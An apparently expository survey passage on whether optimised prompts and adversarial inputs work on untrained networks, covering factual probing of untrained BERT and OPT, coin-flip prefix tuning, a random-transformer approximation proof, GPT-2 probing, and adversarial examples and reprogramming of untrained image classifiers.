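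On the 975 places of the continent task, the vector prompt on untrained BERT scored 72.3%, exactly the majority baseline, and every correct answer was "Antarctica". The human prompt on trained BERT, whose training data included Wikipedia, scored 25.4%. Higher accuracy on this task is therefore not enough to show that a model contains more geographical knowledge.

Zhong and colleagues divided all of LAMA into easy facts, which Naive Bayes or one of the fine-tuned random networks predicted correctly, and hard facts, which none of them did. The continent task has 705 easy facts and 270 hard ones. Since 705 is also 72.3% of 975, the easy facts appear to be the Antarctic places.

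On trained BERT, the human prompt gets 34.0% of the Antarctic places right and 3.0% of the other places. The token prompt gets 98.0% and 27.8%, and the vector prompt gets 99.9% and 50.7%. An untrained network that always outputs "Antarctica" gets 100% and 0%.

So of the 766 places that the token prompt gets right, about 691 are in Antarctica and 75 elsewhere. The human prompt gets about eight places outside Antarctica right. The token prompt does bring out some geography that the human prompt misses, but far less than one would expect from the jump from 25.4% to 78.6%. The human prompt does badly partly because it doesn't make clear that the answer should be a continent. For Snowdon, BERT's output is "Wales" with the human prompt, which is true but isn't a continent, and "Antarctica" with either kind of optimised prompt.

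The Antarctica string beat human prompts on OPT-1.3b. Kervadec and colleagues don't give its score, but making OPT repeat "Antarctica" for every place would probably be enough to beat the human prompts. The string's success is therefore no evidence that jumbled text gives better access to what the model knows. Testing that would require its score on places outside Antarctica.

Banning proper nouns and known answers from the prompts doesn't solve the problem. Shin and colleagues imposed this ban, which Kervadec and colleagues evidently didn't apply in the same way. Yet Zhong and colleagues found that six of Shin and colleagues' prompts for BERT produce the most frequent answer more than 95% of the time, although none contains that answer. One of them includes the word "consecrated" and gives "bishop" for every person in the test. Shin and colleagues admit that their prompts often just make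 the majority answer more likely, and suggest balancing the training data.

The Antarctica string owes something to training. On untrained BERT, the token search got none of the 975 places right, although giving the same word every time would have been right for 705 of them. That required no knowledge of geography, so missing knowledge can't explain the failure. With tokens, even making the network repeat a word was possible only on trained weights. Pretraining probably helps because words tend to recur in real text, so a trained model gives "Antarctica" a higher probability once it has appeared, and because related words, like "consecrated" and "bishop", occur together.

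A vector prompt could make BERT produce the repeated word without trained weights, but it needed them for the 137 or so places outside Antarctica that it got right on trained BERT.

### How much of the advantage survives

Dividing the whole benchmark in the same way gives 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. On the easy facts, human prompts score 41.5%, token prompts 68.2% and vector prompts 75.6%. On the hard facts, they score 24.3%, 26.7% and 33.0%.

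Token prompts beat human prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts and by 2.4 on the hard ones. On BERT, then, most of their advantage comes from facts that a program could have predicted from the training data. The vector prompts keep a larger lead of 8.7 points on the hard facts, so they may be better at retrieving facts stored in the network.

The division into easy and hard facts is rough. BERT may know many of the easy facts, so an answer that could have come from the training data didn't necessarily come from there. Few of the hard facts have the most frequent answer, so a prompt that overuses that answer loses more accuracy on them than it would on a balanced set. Zhong and colleagues also point out that a better program might predict some of the hard facts.

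Capitals offer a separate check because hardly any two places share one, so always giving the same answer is useless. The most frequent answer scores 0.2% on this relation and its inverse ("capital of"), and Naive Bayes scores 0.3%. Human prompts do best here, scoring 68.0% on trained BERT, against 58.0% for token prompts and about 60% for the best vector prompts. So the optimised prompts lose their lead where the training facts don't help in guessing the answer. This is compatible with another reason that Zhong and colleagues suggest, that very few prompts elicit this relation well and a search has trouble finding them.

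Token prompts on trained networks can still do much more than produce the same word every time. Shin and colleagues also tested them on classifying whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In a version with equal numbers of both, token prompts reached 85.7% accuracy on BERT and 87.3% on RoBERTa, while a constant answer would score 50%. Nobody seems to have run this task on random weights.

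### Why the two papers seem to disagree

The two experiments had similar results, but Kervadec and colleagues present their control as proof that effective prompts require training, while Zhong and colleagues present theirs as a warning that a good search can recover a "non-trivial number of 'facts'" from a random network.

The two papers mostly agree. In both, token prompts got almost nothing from random weights, and vector prompts found common answers. The papers differ in how they count those answers. Zhong and colleagues wanted to know how far a score on LAMA overstates what a model has stored, so they count "Antarctica" as correct whenever it is the right answer. Kervadec and colleagues wanted to know whether the prompts work, so they treat a prompt that gives the same answer to every question as a failure, even though the same behaviour can score 16.6% under Zhong and colleagues' count.

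The results may also really differ between the two models. On BERT, the vector prompts scored nearly as high as the best constant answer would. "At best" suggests that on OPT-1.3b they sometimes scored lower than that. One possible reason is that Zhong and colleagues counted only words from a fixed list that comes with LAMA, while Kervadec and colleagues let OPT choose from its whole vocabulary. An untrained network can favour arbitrary tokens. If such a token isn't on the list, it can't be chosen as BERT's answer, but on OPT the prompt has to make another token score higher. The settings may also have suited BERT better, since Zhong and colleagues developed OptiPrompt on that model. Scores for individual tasks on untrained OPT would help to decide between these explanations.

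How one counts also affects conclusions about trained models. In *Learning How to Ask*, Qin and Eisner (2021) also searched for vector prompts and got far better results than earlier methods. They concluded that previous work had underestimated how many facts language models contain. The controls on BERT make this less certain, because some of the improvement may come from the facts used to find the prompts. Qin and Eisner also report that "random initialization is nearly as good as informed initialization", but this refers to the starting values of the prompt in a pretrained network, not to random weights.

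Later summaries can mislead in a similar way. In *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of this research, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) write that optimised prompts "can even retrieve facts from randomly initialized" models. Those models contain no facts to retrieve. The optimised prompt encodes which answers are common and makes the network give them. Youssef and colleagues do recognise the underlying problem, since they consider it unclear whether optimised prompts perform better because they carry new knowledge into the model. They recommend that evaluations account for the distribution of the facts.

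Nobody appears to have repeated either control on a newer model. Rakotonirina and colleagues, including all three OPT study authors, later studied Pythia and OLMo but report searches only on trained weights. They suggest that interest in factual prompts has faded because models now respond so well to ordinary language that using a search to extract facts has become "somewhat obsolete".

The direct evidence therefore comes from BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and OPT, which date from 2018 to 2022, and the largest network had 1.3 billion parameters. The far greater capability of today's trained models wouldn't by itself change the result for untrained ones, but a different architecture might. For instance, a prompt would have fewer favoured tokens to overcome in a Llama-style network like the small one that Li and colleagues tested.

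## Word tokens and free vectors as prompts for untrained networks

Vector prompts got untrained BERT and OPT to produce little beyond the most common answer to factual questions, but they have steered an untrained transformer's output much more effectively on a task that requires no stored knowledge.

### Predicting coin flips

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) used sequences of coin flips. Before each flip, the network outputs a probability of heads. The network isn't given the coin's bias, so it has to estimate it from the earlier flips.

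They gave untrained networks two versions of the task. In the first, "random coins", each sequence comes from a new coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The best possible predictor follows Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n flips. Three heads in ten flips would give 4/12, or 33%. In the second version, the "two-coin mixture", half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and half from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The best predictor identifies the coin within a few flips.

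Genewein and colleagues measure performance by regret, the extra loss compared with an oracle that knows the coin. If τ is the coin's true chance of heads, s the prompt and π the probability that the network assigns to a sequence, the regret after N flips is

R(N) = E[log P(x₁, …, x_N | τ) − log π(x₁, …, x_N | s)],

averaged over coins and sequences. Even the best predictor has some regret, because it starts out not knowing the coin. With natural logarithms, Laplace's rule has a regret of about 1.6 after 50 flips of random coins, while a predictor that always answers 50% has about 9.7. On the two-coin mixture, the best predictor stays below 0.7 and the 50% predictor reaches about 9.6.

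The experiment used two small networks, a transformer with a single attention layer and an LSTM, which is an older design that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. Both turned each symbol into a vector of 128 numbers. The prompt was a prefix of six positions placed before the first flip.

With two symbols and six positions, there are only 64 token prefixes, so Genewein and colleagues tried them all. A vector prefix has 6 × 128 = 768 free numbers, which they tuned by gradient descent for 1,000 steps, each on 256 sequences of 50 flips. They repeated the tuning ten times and tested the result on sequences of 200 flips.

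They also tried two kinds of prefix that lie between tokens and free vectors. In the first, each position holds a blend of heads and tails, such as 30% heads and 70% tails. In the second, each position holds any two real numbers, one for each symbol. Gradient descent can tune both kinds, but the network's embedding layer converts each position into a vector of 128 numbers, and these vectors can only lie on a single plane within the 128-dimensional space.

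On the untrained transformer, only the free vectors worked. They brought its predictions close to the optimum on both tasks for sequences of up to 50 flips, the length used in tuning, although a gap remained. Beyond 50 flips, performance quickly got worse. Extending the prefix from 6 vectors to 25 made hardly any difference. On the untrained LSTM, even free vectors had very little effect. Tuning was slow there and may not have finished, but Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that more steps would have changed this result.

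They conclude that "relatively complex in-context algorithms are easily available in the untrained net". A likely reason, which they didn't test, is that an untrained attention layer already roughly averages its input. With small random weights, it attends about equally to every position, so its output reflects the share of heads. Laplace's rule is also an average, taken over the real flips plus one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. The prefix could act as those imaginary flips and also push the later parts of the network into a range where they turn the share of heads into the right probability.

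This would also explain the decline after 50 flips. The six prefix vectors make up about 10% of positions after 50 flips but 3% after 200, so their influence keeps shrinking beyond the lengths they were tuned for.

The LSTM has no such average. At every step it multiplies its memory by a factor between 0 and 1, called the forget gate. Small random weights put this factor near one half unless the programmer sets it higher. At one half, less than a thousandth of what the LSTM stored from the prefix would remain after ten flips. Pretrained LSTMs responded to prefixes much as pretrained transformers did, so training evidently enables an LSTM to retain the prefix. Whether vector prompts need trained weights therefore depends partly on the architecture.

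The failure of the token prefixes is unusually clear-cut because the search was exhaustive, but there were only 64 prompts to try. The token searches on untrained BERT and OPT had far more possible prompts and tried only a tiny fraction of them.

### What pretraining changed

Genewein and colleagues also pretrained both networks on random coins and then searched for prefixes that would adapt them to a single coin with a 20% chance of heads, for which the ideal prediction is always 20%. No six flips can produce this in a network that follows Laplace's rule. A prefix with no heads leads to a first prediction of 12.5% and one with a single head to 25%, and later flips keep shifting the estimate. To settle on 20%, the network would have to act as if it had already seen a very large number of flips. With a prefix of six free vectors, both pretrained networks predicted optimally over 50 flips and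 only slightly worse than that at 200. None of the 64 token prefixes worked as well.

On the two-coin mixture, no prefix made the pretrained networks optimal, and 25 free vectors didn't either, as Genewein and colleagues had predicted. A network trained on random coins learns to narrow its estimate towards one value. After three heads and three tails it estimates that the coin is roughly fair, and no sequence of flips can change that estimate to "either 20% or 80%". This argument doesn't apply to free vectors, which are unlike anything in the training data. They did improve the predictions, but not enough. Training can therefore also limit what a prompt achieves, when the target conflicts with the assumptions the network has learned.

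### A proof that suitable vectors exist

The coin experiment covers two tasks, but Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove a much more general result. Their network has an embedding step, one attention layer with a single head, and a step that reads off the answer. All its weights are drawn at random from normal distributions. Given a prompt and a point x, it returns one number. Hsu and Lai show how to build a vector prompt that makes this number approximate f(x), for almost every draw of the weights and any function f from a broad class. The same prompt is used for every x.

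The functions are defined on a smooth, bounded surface such as a sphere, or its equivalent in more dimensions (a compact manifold). They must not change too abruptly, which the theorem expresses as a Hölder condition:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|^α, for some constant L and some α between 0 and 1 (0 excluded).

Suppose that x is a place on the globe and f(x) its temperature, and that n weather stations report readings y₁ to yₙ from places x₁ to xₙ. One can estimate the temperature anywhere else by averaging the readings and giving nearby stations more weight. In the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard method from the 1960s, station i gets the weight

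exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h²),

where h sets how quickly a station's influence fades with distance.

An attention layer computes a weighted average as well. Each prompt vector pᵢ contributes a value, and its weight is the exponential of a score that depends on pᵢ and on the question x. The network will therefore reproduce the estimator if each prompt vector stores one station. Its value has to equal the reading yᵢ, and its score has to equal

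x · xᵢ / h² − |xᵢ|² / 2h².

(This leaves out a term that is the same for all stations and cancels in the average.)

Both the value and the score depend linearly on pᵢ, so the requirements are linear equations. A place on the globe has three coordinates, so the part of the score that varies with x gives three equations. The constant part and the reading give one each, making five in total. In most of Hsu and Lai's experiments, each prompt vector had 256 entries, far more than five equations require. A solution exists if the equations are independent, which they are with probability 1 when the weights are random. A standard formula then gives the shortest vector that solves them, so the construction involves no training or search.

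The question also attends to itself, and this adds an unwanted term to the average. Hsu and Lai add a constant β to the score of every prompt vector, which shrinks the unwanted term by a factor of e^β relative to the rest.

On a surface of dimension d, the average squared error falls with the number of prompt vectors n at least as fast as

n^(−2α/(2α + d)),

apart from logarithmic factors. On the globe, with d = 2 and α = 1, this is n^(−1/2), so halving the squared error takes four times as many vectors. On a ten-dimensional surface it would take 64 times as many. For noisy data, no other method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

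The prompt holds all the information about f, with one data point per vector. The random network only compares the question with the stored points and averages the results. A prompt with 800 such vectors could act as a lookup table for 800 facts, whereas OptiPrompt used five vectors for a whole relation. But the table would be of little use for facts outside it. Averaging works for temperatures because nearby places on the globe have similar ones, while random embeddings don't put Nairobi any closer to Mombasa than to Oslo.

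### What the theorem leaves open

Hsu and Lai also tried to find prompts by gradient descent. On the fully random network, it found no useful prompts, and those with few vectors did even worse than a network with trained weights and no prompt. Yet the prompts built from the equations were almost as accurate as the estimator they imitate. When only the attention weights were random and the embedding and readout were simple and fixed, gradient descent worked, and its prompts did slightly better than those built from the equations.

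Hsu and Lai say the failure was almost certainly numerical. They drew the random weights with a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.006 for OPT, and the attention scores in the fully random network became too large for gradient methods to handle. The failure may therefore not recur with the small starting weights that language models normally use. Still, it shows that a random network can have a good prompt that the usual search can't find.

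The theorem also doesn't apply to token prompts. In the globe example, each prompt vector has to satisfy five exact equations, and a vocabulary contains only a fixed list of vectors. OPT's 50,265 tokens would cover about nine levels for each of five quantities if they were spread in the most convenient way. The prompt vectors must also get longer as n grows (roughly in proportion to √n in the globe example, once n is large), but the embeddings in an existing vocabulary have fixed lengths.

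The network in the proof is also much simpler than a language model. It has no feed-forward blocks, residual connections or layer normalisation, and it returns one number instead of text. Hsu and Lai leave deeper networks and output sequences to future work. They mention an experiment by Wang and Lin (2025) in which tuned prompts made randomly initialised transformers memorise finite datasets, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to the network in the proof.

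### Random layers with trained embeddings

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) froze the random layers of a transformer and trained only its embeddings and output layer. This is the reverse of the random-embedding control on BERT.

The networks had two layers and, in the main experiments, a width of 1,024. The four tasks were addition modulo 199 (like adding hours on a 199-hour clock), adding ten-digit numbers, checking whether brackets balance, and reading up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then giving the value paired with one of the markers. Median accuracy over ten random starts was 100% on every task. With trained embeddings, random layers could also produce children's stories that were grammatical but mostly nonsensical.

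The same method needed a wide network. At a width of 16, it got 1.3% of the modular sums right, while a fully trained network of that width got 97.2%. Zhong and Andreas explain that training the embeddings steers the network's activity into a small subspace in which the random layers already perform the right computation. A wide network has more room for such subspaces.

Training the embeddings is a much larger intervention than adding a prompt, which leaves the question as it is, because it changes how the network represents every symbol in the question. The results do show that random layers can move information from one position to another, as the task with markers and values requires. The attention pattern in that task resembled the one that trained networks develop for looking up an earlier item. Random layers can therefore sometimes copy a word from the input, provided that the embeddings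 suit them.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that, if their findings carry over to these tasks, vector prompts on untrained networks should do only slightly worse than trained embeddings. They didn't test this, and results on modular addition give reason to doubt it. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the input embeddings and left the output layer random, accuracy still reached 100% on the other three tasks but fell to 1.2% on new modular sums. A prompt can't change the output layer either, and it has less control over the input than trained embeddings do.

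### A prefix that needed trained weights

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, got a result opposite to that of the coin experiment. They wanted to measure how much grammar GPT-2 has learned. The usual method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal vectors. If the probe can tell nouns from verbs, the vectors presumably contain that information. But the probe may also learn the task by itself from its training examples, so a good method should give a high score for the trained network and a low score for a copy with random weights.

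They compared two ordinary probes with a tuned prefix, using the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers and 117 million parameters). The prefix is stronger than a vector prompt because it inserts freely chosen keys and values, the vectors that attention works with, into every layer instead of placing vectors at the input. It had 200 positions in three of the tasks and 20 in the other two. With 200 positions, it has about 3.7 million adjustable numbers, nearly a thousand times as many as in OptiPrompt's five vectors for BERT.

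Four of the tasks were to identify a word's part of speech, the type of a phrase, the type of a named entity (such as a person or a date), and the role of a phrase in relation to a verb. The fifth was to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The table gives the accuracy that Li and colleagues report, in per cent. The first probe is a small neural network and the second is a logistic regression.

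| Task | Prefix, trained | Neural probe, trained | Logistic probe, trained | Prefix, random weights | Neural probe, random weights | Logistic probe, random weights | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.28 | 94.01 | 89.56 | 13.14 | 47.89 | 38.84 | 12.58 |
| Phrase type | 86.66 | 82.09 | 71.32 | 35.98 | 45.24 | 42.67 | 35.66 |
| Named entity | 93.81 | 88.43 | 87.81 | 15.91 | 35.87 | 29.81 | 15.91 |
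| Semantic role | 85.46 | 84.13 | 77.43 | 33.36 | 53.05 | 47.99 | 33.36 |
| Same referent | 90.54 | 87.05 | 81.21 | 78.33 | 78.33 | 78.33 | 78.33 |

On trained GPT-2, the prefix did best on every task. On random weights, it did worst on four of the five tasks, tied with the probes on the fifth, and never beat the majority baseline by more than 0.6 points. As with the factual prompts on BERT, tuning found little beyond the most common answer, even though the prefix had far more adjustable values.

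The untrained network did contain usable information. The neural probe labelled 47.89% of the parts of speech correctly, presumably because every word has its own random embedding, which lets a classifier learn which tags go with which words. The prefix couldn't get this information to the output. The random output layer can't be the whole reason, because Li and colleagues also gave the answer labels random, fixed output weights on the trained network, where the prefix reached 94.28% accuracy.

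They also ran a version of the part-of-speech task in which every distinct word has a randomly chosen tag. Pretraining can't have taught GPT-2 these tags, so any success must come from the examples used to tune the prefix. The prefix still reached 74.48% on trained weights, but only 7.66% on random weights, about one point above the majority baseline of 6.58%. This is good evidence that training makes a network easier to steer in general, as well as giving it knowledge that a prompt can draw on.

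Li and colleagues tentatively suggest that because the prefix acts inside the layers, it can adjust computations that a trained network already performs, whereas in a random network the noise makes the task hard to learn. But they tuned each prefix for only one pass through the training data, and Hsu and Lai's failed searches are a reminder that better prefixes may exist.

Several differences could explain the contrast with the coin flips. A tagging network has to distinguish thousands of words rather than two symbols, and in GPT-2 the signal must pass through twelve random layers instead of one. The statistic needed for coin flips is also close to what untrained attention already computes. Nobody seems to have varied these factors separately, for example by tuning prefixes for coin flips on deeper untrained networks.

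### Why results for vectors don't carry over to tokens

Every success in prompting networks with random weights involves free vectors. One reason is that a vector can hold far more information than a token, as the forced strings of random characters showed. In the coin experiment, a choice among 64 token prefixes carries six bits, while the vector prefix has 768 adjustable numbers.

Random layers don't use such numbers efficiently. Zhong and Andreas measured this by having networks memorise a table of 262,144 random associations. A fully trained network learned 80.54% of them and stored 2.88 bits per adjustable number. With random layers and trained embeddings, the network learned 4.53% and stored 0.41 bits per number. If a prompt vector for OPT, with its 2,048 entries, stored information at even this low rate, it would still hold about 840 bits, as much as 54 tokens. (This is only a rough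 guide, since the experiment trained embeddings for a whole vocabulary and not a prompt.)

Limited capacity can't explain every failure, however. The coin-flip prefix made of two real numbers per position also failed on the untrained transformer, even though its twelve numbers have unlimited precision and could in principle hold far more than six bits. It could reach only one plane of the embedding space, and the useful vectors evidently lie outside it.

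Genewein and colleagues point out that large language models usually differ in this respect, because they have more tokens than embedding dimensions. OPT has 50,265 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so weighted combinations of its token embeddings can normally reach any point in the space. But a token prompt can use only one whole token at each position, not a weighted combination.

A rough calculation for the smallest GPT-2, untrained, illustrates the effect on attention. The model has 50,257 tokens, a width of 768 and initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. The calculation covers one first-layer attention head at the last input position, which produces the network's answer. Ignoring positional information, the tokens' attention scores are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the highest-scoring token in the vocabulary gets about 1.3. A free vector can point exactly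 in the direction that maximises this head's score, and it then scores about 8.5.

Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so among 50 ordinary tokens, the best token would receive about 7% of the attention and the best free vector about 99%. A free vector can thus make an untrained attention head attend almost entirely to the prompt, while a token can only shift the average slightly. The difference may be smaller in a trained network, because training can give some tokens very high scores.

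If a vector prompt can steer a network with random weights, the architecture and a gradient are enough for some kinds of steering, but typed text might not have the same effect. Likewise, if token prompts fail, the untrained network may still be easy to steer by other means. Image classifiers are closer to the vector case because pixel values can vary almost continuously.

An exhaustive search over a larger set of prompts would strengthen the evidence against token prompts on random weights. A vocabulary of 16 symbols and a prefix of five positions would give about a million prompts, few enough to try every one on a small untrained transformer.

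## Adversarial inputs to untrained image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. For instance, tiny changes to the pixels of a cat photo can make a classifier label it as a computer. For images, random weights are enough to make such attacks possible. Proofs of this exist for several kinds of network, and the simplest case takes only a few lines of algebra.

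### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's d pixel values by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d.

A linear classifier multiplies each of an image's d pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. It puts the image in one class if the total is positive and in another if it is negative. If the pixel values have a typical size of 1, the image, treated as a vector, has a norm of √d. Weights drawn at random with a typical size of 1/√d give the weight vector w a norm of about 1.

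Each term in the sum then has a typical size of 1/√d and a random sign, so the terms largely cancel. A sum of d such terms has a typical size of √d × 1/√d = 1. An attacker can avoid the cancellation by moving every pixel in the direction that its weight favours. If f(x) is positive, a shift of length s against w gives

x′ = x − s · w/|w|, so that f(x′) = f(x) − s|w| ≈ f(x) − s.

Since f(x) is about 1, a shift of length about 1 flips the sign. With d = 10,000, the image has a norm of 100, so the shift is 1% of the image's length and changes a typical pixel by 0.01. A random shift of the same length would change the output by only about 0.01. The more pixels an image has, the smaller the necessary change is relative to the image. This happens with weights that have never been trained.

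A single shift can also work for nearly all images. A shift of length 3 along w raises every image's total by about 3, which makes the total positive for roughly 99.9% of random images. Such a shift resembles a prompt that makes a network give the same answer to every question.

### Networks with more layers

Most image networks aren't linear. Many use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. With one hidden layer of k units, the output is

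f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁ · x) + … + a_k max(0, w_k · x),

where each w_j is now a whole list of weights. As long as no unit switches on or off, this function is exactly linear. A short shift switches only a small share of the units, so the gradient hardly changes and the argument for the linear classifier nearly holds.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied random networks of any fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, for nearly every draw of the weights, following the gradient from a given input flips the output's sign within a distance of about |x|/√d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed the narrowing condition for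 networks with one hidden layer. They proved that a single gradient step is enough for ReLU networks if the hidden layer is somewhat wider than the input, but not exponentially wide.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) covers random ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers, provided the narrowest layer isn't extremely narrow compared with the widest. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the upper limit on width and allows many activation functions besides ReLU. Its result also holds in the limit of infinite width, so extra width alone doesn't protect an untrained network.

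These theorems concern very large networks, and some require sizes far beyond what is practical. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires the narrowest layer to have at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max the largest width and C an unspecified constant. Even with C = 1 and a single hidden layer, that would take more than 10⁷⁰⁰ units. The condition is surely much stricter than necessary, because Bubeck and colleagues found the effect in small networks. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 units, a gradient step flipped the sign in all 10,000 trials. Networks with up to six hidden layers also reached 100%, but they had to be larger.

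However, not every network with random weights is vulnerable. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that if a suitably wide network has at least d³ layers, where d is the number of input dimensions, its output is probably almost the same for all inputs of equal norm, so changing an input's direction can't flip the output's sign. For an image of 784 pixels, that is about 480 million layers. Nobody knows how quickly the vulnerability fades at depths in between.

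The four papers deal with fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. Image classifiers are more often convolutional, applying the same small filters across the whole picture. *Existence of adversarial examples for random convolutional networks* (Amit Daniely, 2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) deal with convolutional networks.

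### Do trained classifiers fail for the same reason?

Daniely and Schacham also trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones. The images had a norm of 28, and for most of them gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. That scale is consistent with the theorems on random weights, in which the distance is about 1 up to constant and logarithmic factors.

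The agreement doesn't prove that the cause is the same. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training, and a rival explanation is that adversarial examples exploit features the network learned from its data.

Another argument, which Montanari and Wu trace through several earlier papers, doesn't depend on the weights. If inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d and a classifier of any kind assigns half of the sphere to each class, then in high dimensions at least 99.7% of inputs have a point of the other class within a distance of about 3. That is 3% of the norm when d = 10,000. But photos aren't spread evenly over a sphere, and the argument explains only why adversarial examples exist, not why one gradient step can find them.

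### Giving an image classifier a new task

Flipping a sign is much easier than answering a new kind of question correctly. The closest counterpart to a factual prompt is adversarial reprogramming, in which a fixed pattern of pixels makes a classifier perform a different task. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, used six networks that sort photos into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They placed a handwritten digit in the middle of a large image and let the first ten ImageNet categories stand for the digits 0 to 9. Gradient descent then adjusted the frame around the digit until the network classified the digits, while the network's weights stayed fixed. In an image 299 pixels wide with three colour channels, the frame has about 266,000 adjustable numbers, about 70 times as many as five vectors for BERT.

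A linear classifier can't be reprogrammed in this way. If x is the digit and p the frame, its output is v · x + u · p, where v and u are fixed weights. The frame adds the same amount to the score whatever the digit, so it can favour one answer but can't change how the classifier responds to the digit's pixels. Reprogramming therefore has to exploit the network's nonlinear parts, whereas the sign flip works because the network is nearly linear over short distances. A frame can move the input further than that because its pixels can take any value in the allowed range.

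Elsayed and colleagues ran the same search on copies of the six networks with random weights. The table gives the copies' percentage accuracy on digits that the search hadn't used, and results from a later experiment by Englert and Lazić.

| Network | Trained, frame (Elsayed and colleagues) | Random weights, frame (Elsayed and colleagues) | Random weights, frame (Englert and Lazić) | Random weights, blend (Englert and Lazić) |
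|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.53 | 45.39 | 77.3 | 90.2 |
| Inception V4 | 96.46 | 18.61 | – | – |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.44 | 11.35 | – | – |
| ResNet V2 50 | 94.96 | 93.25 | 77.1 | 88.8 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.64 | 17.56 | 78.3 | 90.9 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.34 | 10.32 | 33.6 | 72.0 |

In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, only one untrained network came close to its trained counterpart. The networks with the lowest scores seem to have given the same answer for every image. The 10,000 test images include 1,135 ones and 1,032 twos, so a network that always answered "1" would score 11.35%, and one that always answered "2" would score 10.32%. These are exactly the scores of Inception-ResNet V2 and ResNet V2 152. The frames probably made these networks repeat themselves, as vector prompts did with untrained BERT.

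When Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the digits' pixels, the trained networks still scored between 96.8% and 97.2%, so their advantage didn't come from any likeness between digits and photos. Training seems to have made the networks easier to steer in general, as with the random word tags on GPT-2.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that a network's original task matters for reprogramming, but they were surprised that random networks did so badly. They couldn't tell whether no good frames existed or the search had failed to find them. They also raised the possibility that the random weights were poorly scaled.

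### A problem of scale

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, pursued this last explanation. In a deep network, small errors of scale build up. If each of 50 layers shrinks the signal by 20%, about 0.001% of it remains, and if each layer enlarges it by 20%, it grows about 9,000-fold. Image networks often control this with batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales the signals using a recorded mean and variance. During training, the network updates both from the images it processes. But in the software that Englert and Lazić used, a new network starts with a recorded mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the normalisation has no effect until training begins.

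They passed one batch of 50 images of pure noise through each untrained network, recorded the mean and variance at every normalisation layer, and then froze these statistics along with the weights. This step used no real images or labels and did not change the random weights. They then searched for reprogramming patterns on six architectures, with five random draws of the weights for each.

They tried two ways of combining the digit with the pattern. One was the frame Elsayed and colleagues had used, and the table gives the results for the nearest digit size, about a tenth of the image's width. The other enlarged the digit to full size and blended it into the pattern, with the digit contributing 4.6% of each pixel value. The blend worked better. Two architectures Elsayed and colleagues hadn't tested, EfficientNet-B0 and an older ResNet-50, reached 91.8% and 91.1%.

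So networks with random weights can be reprogrammed, at least to recognise digits. It is less clear how far the scale problem explains the earlier failures, because Englert and Lazić report no run in which they changed only the normalisation, and their search settings also differed from the earlier ones. With the frame, their untrained ResNet V2 50 scored 77.1%, compared with 93.25% for the one in the earlier experiment. They also didn't reprogram trained networks, so there are no trained scores to compare with the high scores for the blend. With the frame, untrained versions of three of the four architectures that both teams tested still scored roughly 20 points below the trained versions, and untrained ResNet V2 152 scored about 60 points below.

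Results also varied widely between random draws. The frame on ResNet V2 152 averaged 33.6%, with a standard deviation of 25.9 points. Englert and Lazić found that where the spread was this large, some searches failed completely while others succeeded. Scores were also lower on harder tasks. With the same blend, accuracy across the six architectures ranged from 70% to 77% on pictures of clothing and from 43% to 76% on handwritten Japanese characters.

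### Why a random network can take on a new task

Englert and Lazić also prove that suitable patterns exist in a simple case. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units with random weights, and no more units than input pixels. The task is to distinguish noisy copies of a black-and-white template φ from noisy copies of its negative.

Each unit tends to respond to one of the two templates, and its output weight pushes the answer towards one of the two classes. In about half of the units these happen to match, so the unit helps, and in the other half it pushes towards the wrong class. The pattern p has to switch off the unhelpful units and leave the others alone. If m units are unhelpful, this means

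w_j · p = 0 for each helpful unit, and w_j · p = −√(d/m) for each unhelpful one.

The k units give k linear equations for the d pixel values of p, which have a solution with probability 1 when k is at most d. The negative value keeps the unhelpful units at zero for almost all inputs, and the remaining units together give the right answer. For large d, the accuracy can be arbitrarily close to 100%, provided the noise and the size of the inputs stay within certain limits.

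When there are far fewer units than pixels, this pattern's norm is about √d, the same as a typical image's in the linear example, so it is not a small change. Like the vector prompts that Hsu and Lai built from equations, it comes from solving for the input directly, so the proof doesn't show that gradient descent would find it.

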